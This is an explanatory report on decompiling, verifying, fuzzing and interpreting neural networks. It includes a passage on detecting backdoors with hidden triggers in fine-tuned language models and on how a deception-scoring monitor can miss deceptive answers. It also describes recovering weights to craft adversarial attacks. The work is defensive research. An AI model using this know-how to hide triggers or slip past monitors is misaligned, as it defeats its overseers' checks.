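Decompilation, mathematical proof, fuzzing and version comparison all work on some neural networks. Decompilers can recover a network's weights from machine code almost perfectly, and verifiers can prove that a small network obeys a rule for every input in a range. But a proof requires an exact statement of the rule, and nobody can yet write one for much of what an operator wants to know about a language model.

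### Recovering a network from an executable

An operator who buys a product with a neural network inside may not have a weight file. Makers of small devices often use a special compiler, such as TVM or Glow, to turn a network and its weights into machine code that runs fast on a cheap processor. An ordinary decompiler is little help with this code, because its output is nested loops that multiply numbers from one part of memory by numbers from another and add the products, mixed with bit operations from the compiler's optimisations.

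*DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a decompiler that recognises this arithmetic. It runs one pass through each loop with symbols in place of numbers to get a formula for what the loop computes. One pass is enough because these loops usually repeat the same calculation on different numbers. The decompiler then compares the formula with templates for known types of layer. The memory addresses in the formula show where the weights are and which earlier layer supplies the inputs.

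The researchers tested the decompiler DnD on 15 binaries, which they made by compiling three networks in several ways. DnD recovered the original arrangement of layers from all 15, and each recovered network gave the same labels as the original on 10,000 test inputs. They also copied an image classifier off a commercial microcontroller board. Using the recovered weights, they calculated tiny changes to images that cut the classifier's accuracy from 88.4 to 11.4 per cent. An attack without the weights cut it only to 57.3 per cent, so these decompilers are useful to attackers as well as operators.

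Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tested their tool, BTD, on larger networks in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*. It produced a correct network from 59 of 65 executables. One was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, which BTD recovered with an error rate below 0.1 per cent from one compiler's output and with no errors from another's. When the researchers recompiled the correct networks, the new executables behaved like the originals on every test input. In one failure, BTD could not recover about 73,000 of a layer's weights because the compiler had stored that layer's weights in an unusual order.

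Ghidra does far worse on ordinary programs, as the earlier tests showed, because their code is much less regular than network code. A network has few types of layer, each with an exact mathematical definition, and its code makes no system calls. Any valid input, even a meaningless image, runs every layer of such a network, so one run reveals how they all connect. An ordinary program runs the code for a special case only when that case occurs.

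*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that BTD's results depended partly on overlap between its training and test data. For one compiler, about 58 per cent of the training data also appeared in the test data. With the overlap removed, BTD often misidentified layers, especially in the output of other compiler versions. The paper's own tool, which combines Ghidra with a language model, recovered nearly identical networks from 88 executables, and after error correction all of them gave the right outputs. From eight more executables with compressed weights, it recovered networks whose accuracy averaged only 72 per cent. This is a significant weakness because small devices often need compressed weights to save memory.

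DnD and BTD can't handle code for graphics processors or other AI accelerators, and neither was designed for obfuscated code. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) observes executables as they run, which extends the range of code that can be analysed. It was used on a network compiled with a closed-source compiler.

A good decompiler gives the operator of a sealed product roughly what anyone can download with an open-weight model. The operator can then run the network away from the device, compare it with public models and run a verifier on it. But a weight file doesn't explain the network's behaviour, so a separate line of research tries to find meaning in the weights.

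### Turning program proofs into network proofs

A network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a limit on the output, and tries either to prove that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set or to find an input that breaks it. Tools for verifying ordinary programs usually can't do this directly, as *DeepSafe* (2017) notes, so researchers adapted two of the underlying methods. The first, abstract interpretation, tracks ranges of values, as Ghidra can. The second, constraint solving, turns the network into equations and inequalities and searches for a solution that breaks the limit.

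A very small network is enough to show how both work. Its inputs, a and b, each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

where ReLU is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the output controls a valve and must never exceed 1.5.

The simplest form of abstract interpretation, interval arithmetic, bounds each part separately. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same a and b. The first term reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second only when a = 0 and b = 1, so they cannot both be 1 at once.

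Splitting the problem into two cases gives the true bound. If a is at least as large as b, the second term is zero and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first term is zero and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, so the valve is safe for every input in the range.

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states. That is up to about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle to applying constraint solvers to networks.

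A better approximation can sometimes avoid the cases altogether. When x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a's and b's cancel, which proves the true bound without splitting. In a deep network, each line leaves a gap above the real value, and the gaps accumulate from layer to layer. The best verifiers therefore start with straight-line bounds and split only when those bounds are too loose to settle the question.

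#### Reluplex and aircraft collisions

*Reluplex* (2017) made constraint solving practical for networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. It extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. A network's weighted sums are already linear, and only the ReLUs are not. Reluplex lets each ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input at first, then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains.

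To check whether the valve network's output can reach 1.5, a solver of this kind might first set each term to 0.75, with a and b equal. This breaks the ReLU rule, because both terms must be zero when a − b is zero. The solver can repair the first term by raising a − b to 0.75, but then b − a is negative and the second term must be zero. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits one ReLU into its two cases and finds that neither allows 1.5. In a larger network, most of the saving comes from the many ReLUs that never need splitting.

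The researchers tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system contains 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the position and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions, such as a sharp left turn. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

In 2018, researchers at ETH Zurich applied abstract interpretation to neural networks with a tool called AI2. AI2 could track a separate range for each value, but it could also track shapes that preserve some of the relationships between values, such as the fact that b − a is always the negative of a − b.

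### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Three tools can now solve all 186 standard verification problems for ACAS Xu, with a limit of just under two minutes for each problem. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found inputs that violate it in the other 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run one of these tools from MATLAB, which many control engineers already use.

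The results come from an annual competition. It had eight teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. These are α,β-CROWN's results on four of the test sets.

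| What the network does | Weights | Numbers that can vary in the input | Questions settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generates a road image and estimates the distance to the vehicle in it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sorts small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

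The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are far larger than the photograph classifiers, but for the generators a verifier has to consider changes in only five numbers. The comparison isn't exact, because the people who set the photograph questions had removed the easiest ones.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, with 138 million weights. The questions about it ranged from the effect of changing a single pixel to the effect of slightly changing all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they use more complicated operations than ReLU. The competition's two image-classifying transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers had cut the number of layers and replaced one standard operation with a simpler one. The two networks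 classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The gpt-oss model that EdgeRunner adapted for military use has about 20 billion weights, more than 250,000 times as many as either of these transformers.

Most of the questions about photographs concerned robustness. An engineer chooses one photograph, allows every pixel to become slightly lighter or darker, and asks the verifier to prove that the label never changes. A proof for one photograph of a tank covers a huge number of nearly identical images, but not a photograph of the same tank in snow, because snow changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

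#### Can operators trust the verifier?

A bug in a verification tool can make its proofs wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from a tool with a late bug. These counts may be too low, because the competition's organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance and can catch a false proof only if another tool finds an input that violates the property.

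Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Two researchers created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its success suggests that people can use AI to build verifiers with much less work, but operators would still want to check the verifiers' answers independently. They can easily check a claimed violation by running the network on the input said to cause it. The organisers eventually want tools to write out every step of a claimed proof so that a separate program can check it, much as byte-exact matching checks an agent's decompiled code.

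Rounding is another difficulty. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but processors round numbers, and two processors can round differently. An output very close to a limit may therefore fall on one side of it in the proof and the other on the device. An operator can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than the equipment needs.

### Fuzzing a program that never crashes

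On ordinary programs, a fuzzer looks for crashes and keeps the inputs that reach new code. Neither signal is much use on a network, which returns numbers for almost any input and usually runs the same code every time. Three ReLUs can reproduce the valve controller's hidden date condition without a branch:

ReLU(year − 2030) − 2 × ReLU(year − 2031) + ReLU(year − 2032)

In 2031 the result is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. In 2032 it is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and in 2040 it is 10 − 18 + 8 = 0. It is also zero in every year before 2031, so a later layer could open the valve whenever the result is 1.

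Researchers have tried recording which units activate as a substitute for recording which code runs. In this network, a test with the year 2020 leaves all three ReLUs inactive, and a test with 2040 activates all three. Together the two tests put every unit in both states, but neither contains the trigger.

Most network fuzzers instead look for an input that breaks a stated property. They can change inputs at random, but it is often faster to calculate which small change would push the output towards the limit, using the same calculus that adjusts weights in training. This works on many photographs. It fails on the date network if the search starts in 2010, because the output is flat there, so the calculation gives no direction. A verifier checking that the output stays below 0.5 for all years from 2000 to 2099 could find the peak by splitting the range at 2030, 2031 and 2032.

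Finding violations is much easier than proving that there are none, as the competition entry SuperSimple shows. It uses this calculation to search for a bad input, then attempts a quick proof without splitting. It found 1,007 violations, 85 per cent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27 per cent as many.

Another tool, SobolBox, does not use the weights, so an operator could apply its approach to a vendor's hosted model. It tries inputs spread evenly across the allowed range, then searches more closely around those that gave the highest and lowest outputs. SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations in ACAS Xu, but its reports that a property holds are only well-informed guesses, and two of its answers in the main track were wrong.

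These violations were accidental, and a planted trigger could be much harder to find. One of the competition's test sets includes violations that are hard for standard searches to find, so that the organisers can catch verifiers that report a proof when a search has merely failed.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Ghidra can match the functions in two versions of an ordinary program. Comparing a fine-tuned network with its base model is easier, because the owner can subtract the base model's weights from the new ones. But fine-tuning often changes almost every weight a little, so the list of differences can be as long as the original file.

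Researchers look for patterns in these differences, an approach they call model diffing. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, and fine-tuning adds 0.2 to both weights of one unit and 0.1 to both weights of the other. If both inputs are 1, the units' sums rise by 0.4 and 0.2. If the inputs are 1 and −1, neither sum changes. The four weight changes follow a single pattern, in which each unit's sum changes in proportion to the total of the inputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds such patterns in tables of millions of weight changes and ranks them by strength.

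*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes *Watch the Weights*, a method that extracts the strongest patterns from each layer and uses them to flag suspicious inputs. It needs no knowledge of the trigger or the training data, which helps an owner who has only the two models.

Other researchers compare activations instead of weights. They run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) identifies the words in the model's vocabulary that this difference most strongly favours. If a contractor had fine-tuned a model on battlefield medicine, words such as "tourniquet" might be among them. A language model can then use these words, and text produced by amplifying the difference, to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

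That method worked on models with a narrow new purpose or trait, including false facts, forbidden words and the traits from the subliminal learning experiments. None of these models had a backdoor with a trigger, which could be harder to detect this way because the two models may behave almost identically on any text without the trigger.

The published scores don't show whether weights or activations are the better guide. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that *Watch the Weights* was scored on flagging individual inputs to models with backdoors, while the activation method was scored on describing whole models without backdoors. An owner choosing between the methods needs a test of both on the same models.

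Even a clear difference can be hard to attribute. If a researcher examines the base model on general text and the new version on military text, an unfamiliar feature may come from the model or from the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes separating the two causes by changing the text and the model one at a time and recording which features appear at each step. It also describes training a small correction that makes part of the base model compute what the new version computes, so researchers can study the correction by itself.

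*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) considers how best to find features that belong to only one of two models. A crosscoder learns features from both models together, and researchers then pick out those that only one model uses. The paper's hypothesis is that this is too indirect for finding backdoors, and that it is better to learn features directly from the differences between the models' activations.

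All these methods need the right base model, and they reveal only what changed. If the base model already had a backdoor that fine-tuning didn't change, subtracting the base model removes the evidence of it.

For small networks, verification could guarantee how closely two versions agree. The competition's new format for writing properties can describe more than one network at once, so an engineer could use it to state that, for every input in a given range, an updated controller's output must stay within 0.1 of the old one's. If a verifier proved this, the engineer could apply much of the evidence gathered about the old version to the new one without explaining either set of weights.

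### Writing down what must never happen

Almost all ordinary programs share some rules, such as that they shouldn't crash, and DARPA's contest systems relied on these rules to recognise flaws. Neural networks have few such rules. Even robustness to small input changes isn't always desirable, because a small change to a photograph of a road sign might turn a 3 into an 8, and then the label should change.

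Engineers can write useful rules when a network's inputs and outputs are physical quantities. For example, one of the competition's test sets contains networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid. The rules limit how far the plans can depart from the requirements on generator output, voltage, the load on each line and the balance of power. An operator can understand these limits without knowing what any weight does. If the year is an input, an engineer can also answer the mission question about dates by asking for a proof that changing the year never changes the decision.

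Rules about meaning are much harder to write. The image generators in the competition were supposed to produce a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula measures the distance to a vehicle in an arbitrary picture, so the designers used another network to estimate it. A successful proof shows that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the estimating network mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, the proof is still valid but the picture is wrong.

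The competition's language test, safeNLP, has a similar weakness. One of its two networks is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated several rewordings of each such question and used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers. The lowest and highest values of each number defined a box, and verifiers had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere inside it.

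A user can still word the question in a way the designers didn't generate, and the numbers for that wording may fall outside the box. The box may also contain sentences that mean something else. The proof covers only a classifier with about 4,000 weights, and the language model that produces the 30 numbers remains unverified.

"Never deceive the user" is harder still. Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what is true, what the user already believes and, on most definitions, what the speaker knows or intends. An engineer can't set a limit on any of these directly, because none of them appears as a number in a language model's inputs or outputs. A developer can train another network to score answers for deception and set a limit on the score. But even if a verifier could handle something as large as a language model, it would prove only that the model never produces an answer that the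 scoring network rates as deceptive, and the model could still produce deceptive answers that the scoring network misses.

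## Can the weights of a trained network be read as a program?

Researchers have recovered short, readable programs from a few small networks that learned simple tasks. With large language models, they can read only fragments, such as some of the steps behind one answer. They call this work mechanistic interpretability, and many see it as a form of decompilation.

### Weights as a binary

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the comparison in 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The first two columns below are Olah's. A neuron is one unit in a layer.

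| Ordinary program | Neural network | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | Weights | Fairly well. Both determine behaviour, but nobody wrote source code for the weights. |
| Processor | Architecture | Very well. A few pages of mathematics describe the architecture completely. |
| Contents of memory | Activations | Well. Both hold the results of earlier steps. |
| Variable | Neuron or feature | Poorly, if several features share a neuron. |

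Programmers understand a large program by reading its code, which covers every input in a limited space, because nobody could understand it by listing its output for each input. Olah points out that weights are also a finite description of everything a network can do. The date network from the previous section computes ReLU(year − 2030) − 2 × ReLU(year − 2031) + ReLU(year − 2032). Anyone who can read this formula can see that something happens in 2031 without testing any years.

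In some ways a network is easier to analyse than a binary. Every operation is visible, and the same input produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers can stop the calculation anywhere, change one number and see how the output changes. Some binaries can also detect a debugger or stay encrypted until they run, which weights can't do.

But the numbers have no names. Olah's example is the line `y = x + 5`, which a reader can't interpret without knowing what x and y are. Analysts of binaries have the same problem, but they can often trace a value to its source, as with the year in the valve function. In a network, most activations depend to some degree on all the inputs, so tracing one back seldom leads to a single source.

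Anyone reading the weights as a program also has to decide what counts as a variable. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. Olah thinks operations such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, likewise encourage networks to keep one feature in each neuron, but he thinks many neurons don't fit this pattern. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in Inception v1, an early image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

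### Three features in two numbers

One explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a vehicle-spotting network must record whether a photograph contains a tank, snow or fire using only two activations. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
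| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Fire | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adding the products. A photograph of a tank alone gives activations of 1 and 0, so the reading for "tank" is 1 and the readings for the other two features are −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving exactly the right answer. When a photograph contains several features, their activations add up.

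| In the photograph | Readings for tank, snow, fire | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Tank and snow | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Tank, snow and fire | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If a later unit reports a tank only when the reading is above 0.7, it will miss every tank in snow. Sharing therefore works well only for features that rarely appear together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a tiny network to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, the network represented 30 of them, with one neuron each, and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it began to pack them together, including in triangles like this one.

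Control software can also pack eight valve settings into one byte, but each setting has its own bit, so an analyst can always read all eight. A network's features, however, interfere with one another, and the weight file doesn't record how many there are or which directions represent them.

### Do neurons really mix unrelated things?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely wrong. He revisits the circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, which introduced superposition to the field. A car feature in Inception v1 appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. He explains the neuron that responds to both cats and cars by a V shape that they share, according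 to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained Inception v1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in the retrained version. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs.

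Cammarata says that many neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He acknowledges that the estimate of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

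In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who listed only the texts that activate it might not see what connects them. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But a neuron can serve unrelated purposes on different occasions, so an analyst can't always work out from its label why the model used it.

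In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into groups of neurons called experts, only some of which process each token. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents describe neurons in words. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, because a neuron for Colorado is easier to distinguish from one for cookery than from one for Utah.

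*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models to see how the number of neurons needed for each token changes with model size. Each model was allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, 21.5 per cent against 37.9. But it has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even at one second per neuron, an analyst would take more than three days to read those needed for one token.

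Linsefors (2026) proposes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be right about different parts of a model. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Linsefors expects features to share space in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the neurons, where sharing would cause too much interference.

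Other experts thought the claims went too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much, while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought the field could explain under 0.01 per cent of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because knowing what most variables in a program stand for helps a great deal but doesn't explain what the program does with them.

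### Networks compiled from known programs

Researchers can test whether they can read a program in a network by starting with a network whose program they know. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that produces such networks by turning programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do.

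To find what share of the commands in a valve's log were "open", a RASP program could mark each command 1 if it is "open" and 0 otherwise, then average the marks up to each command. Tracr would assign one activation to the mark and another to the average. It would set the weights of an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so that the layer attends equally to all the commands up to that point. For the log "open, open, close, open", the second activation would be (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75 at the last command.

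Researchers can test an interpretability method by compiling a known program into a transformer's weights and checking whether the method recovers it. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on anything harder. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections of such tests, one of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and one of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since each variable has its own place and most of the weights are zero. Some researchers make the test more realistic by converting compiled networks into ones whose weights look more like those produced by training, though the programs are still small.

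### Recovering a program from a trained network

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tasks such as copying text and checking brackets, then extracted programs from the weights.

The method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP. Transformers rescale their activations at several points, and the translation treats each rescaling as multiplication by a fixed number. Where this is accurate, the RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network. But the program is enormous, because it lists every route that information can take through the network. Each attention layer has several heads, which move information in different ways. With four heads per layer, the program has 11 variables after one layer, 56 after two and, by the same rule, about 550 million after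 twelve.

In the second step, the researchers shorten the program by removing parts and checking whether its predictions change, much as a decompiler deletes operations whose results are never used. Where they can, they replace a table of numbers with a simple operation, such as "look for an earlier copy of this token". They accept the shortened program if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, its predictions match the network's at every position that counted in training.

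The results were often readable. One program found the most common symbol by counting how often each appeared. Another copied text by finding where the current token had occurred before and repeating what came next. A third kept count of open brackets. All of these came from networks that still worked on inputs longer than any they had trained on. Decompilation failed on networks that couldn't handle longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these had learned something more tangled than a program.

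A failed decompilation could therefore be a useful warning, though it could also just reflect the limits of the method, which currently works only on small networks with an older way of representing word order. A 90 per cent match also allows different behaviour on one input in ten, which is enough to miss a hidden condition. The game decompilers checked for a byte-exact match, which allows no difference in behaviour.

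### Feature dictionaries

For large language models, nobody has a full translation to shorten. Most researchers begin by looking for features in the activations. They record millions of activations as the model processes text, then train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its simplest form, training minimises

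(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the entries used)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise long descriptions. In the tank example, the activations (1, 0) are exactly "tank at strength 1". They are also exactly "tank at strength 2, plus snow and fire at strength 1 each". Both descriptions have no error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly and give it a name.

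In 2023 Anthropic trained dictionaries of several thousand entries or more on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In 2024 it trained one with 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The entries accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in activations at the one point in the model that the dictionary covered. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When its researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had evidently lost a good deal of information that GPT-4 needed.

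Dictionaries also have no natural size. One entry in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one, and it isn't clear which version describes the model correctly. Worse, dictionaries built for networks with random weights can contain entries that look meaningful and score well on common measures, so some of the structure must come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

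### Tracing one answer

A dictionary lists possible variables but doesn't show how the model computes with them. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers addressed this with circuit tracing. They replaced the model's neurons with a substitute trained to predict each layer's output from its input using features. For one prompt at a time, they added corrections wherever the substitute differed from the original and kept the attention patterns from the original run. The remaining calculation is simple enough to work out how much each feature contributed to every later one, and a diagram of the strongest contributions shows a path from prompt to answer.

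When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step instead of a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

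For an 18-layer research model, the substitute without corrections predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The corrections mark what the researchers couldn't explain. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Holding the attention layers fixed leaves another large part unexplained, since the drawing doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

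A newer version of the method doesn't use the substitute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave descriptions as short as those from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. This removes one source of error, because neurons are part of the model itself, but it doesn't make the circuit apply to any other prompt.

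### Dividing up the weights

Features describe the values that pass through a network, while the weights determine how the network transforms those values. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a way to divide the weights themselves into parts that each perform one task.

Take a layer with two inputs, perhaps from two pressure sensors, and two units. The first unit's weights are 3 and 1, and the second's are 1 and 3. None of the four numbers means much alone, but the table is the sum of two simpler ones:

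| | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Part that responds to the total | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Part that responds to the difference | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If both sensors read 1, the original layer gives 4 and 4. The first part alone also gives 4 and 4, and the second gives 0 and 0, so an analyst could delete the second part for that input without changing the result. If the sensors read 1 and −1, only the second part affects the result.

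Programs that look for such parts have to meet four conditions. The parts must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, as few as possible should matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the others must not change the output. The last condition covers every combination because two errors can cancel. If one supposedly unused part adds 5 and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output the same, but removing only one changes it, which shows that both were active. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains how an earlier version of the method learned which parts mattered for each input, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

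That version tried combinations at random. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for the combination that does the most damage. They tested their method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about a three-hundredth as many as EdgeRunner's model. It identified functions spread over several attention heads, which earlier methods had struggled to separate. The researchers traced how the model chooses between words such as "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They then edited by hand the part that predicts emotions, and the model changed as they intended. An extra table for each layer holds whatever the named parts don't account for, so the unexplained remainder is visible.

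Dividing all of a network's weights into parts takes a lot of computing power. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that uses less by looking only for the parts that process chosen data. An operator with only one question about the mission might prefer this. But the chosen data has to include the relevant inputs, and an operator looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know what they are.

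### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI's researchers tried making the network simpler from the start. In November 2025 they described small transformers, trained on Python code, with nearly all their weights forced to zero during training. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron connected to just a few others.

The researchers then chose simple tasks and deleted everything that a task didn't need, replacing each deleted activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about sixteen times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which a person can follow in full, closes a piece of quoted text with the right mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

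The researchers estimated that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A customer ordering a small network for a narrow job might accept these limits. The method does little for someone with an inherited model, although the researchers have begun training sparse networks to mirror parts of existing ones.

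### How to check an explanation

Suppose an analyst says that the valve function opens the valve when the pressure is above 80. This explanation matches all the plant's logs from 2020 to 2026, and it predicts exactly what happens when the pressure is changed partway through a run, but it omits what the function does in 2031.

The omission is obvious in the binary because eight of the function's nineteen bytes compare the second input with 2031 and jump if it differs, and the analyst has not accounted for them. Recompiling the explanation would produce code without those bytes. Explanations of trained networks nearly always leave part of the network unexplained, so a missing condition doesn't stand out.

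Researchers therefore use weaker checks. One is to put the simplified version in the network's place and measure how much worse it predicts. This measures completeness only on average. Suppose a model's average loss is 2 per token, and the simplified version ruins a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 tokens, adding 10 to the loss each time. The average rises by 0.0001, or 0.005 per cent. An allowed increase of 2.9 per cent, like the one in the neuron experiments, could hide hundreds of such behaviours. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for starting this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone ran into it. Average scores on ordinary text are poor evidence that a simplified version would help with this.

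The other common check is to intervene, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped Texas for California. An intervention can show that a feature affects the model's output, which looking at examples cannot. But the feature's meaning may depend on the strength of the intervention. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single set of numbers that, when added to a language model's activations, steered it towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found two sets that each steered the model towards one task but, added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. These examples show that a label tested at one strength may be wrong at another, but Hewitt deliberately searched for them, so they don't show that ordinary features behave this way.

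### Is it worth trying to read the whole network?

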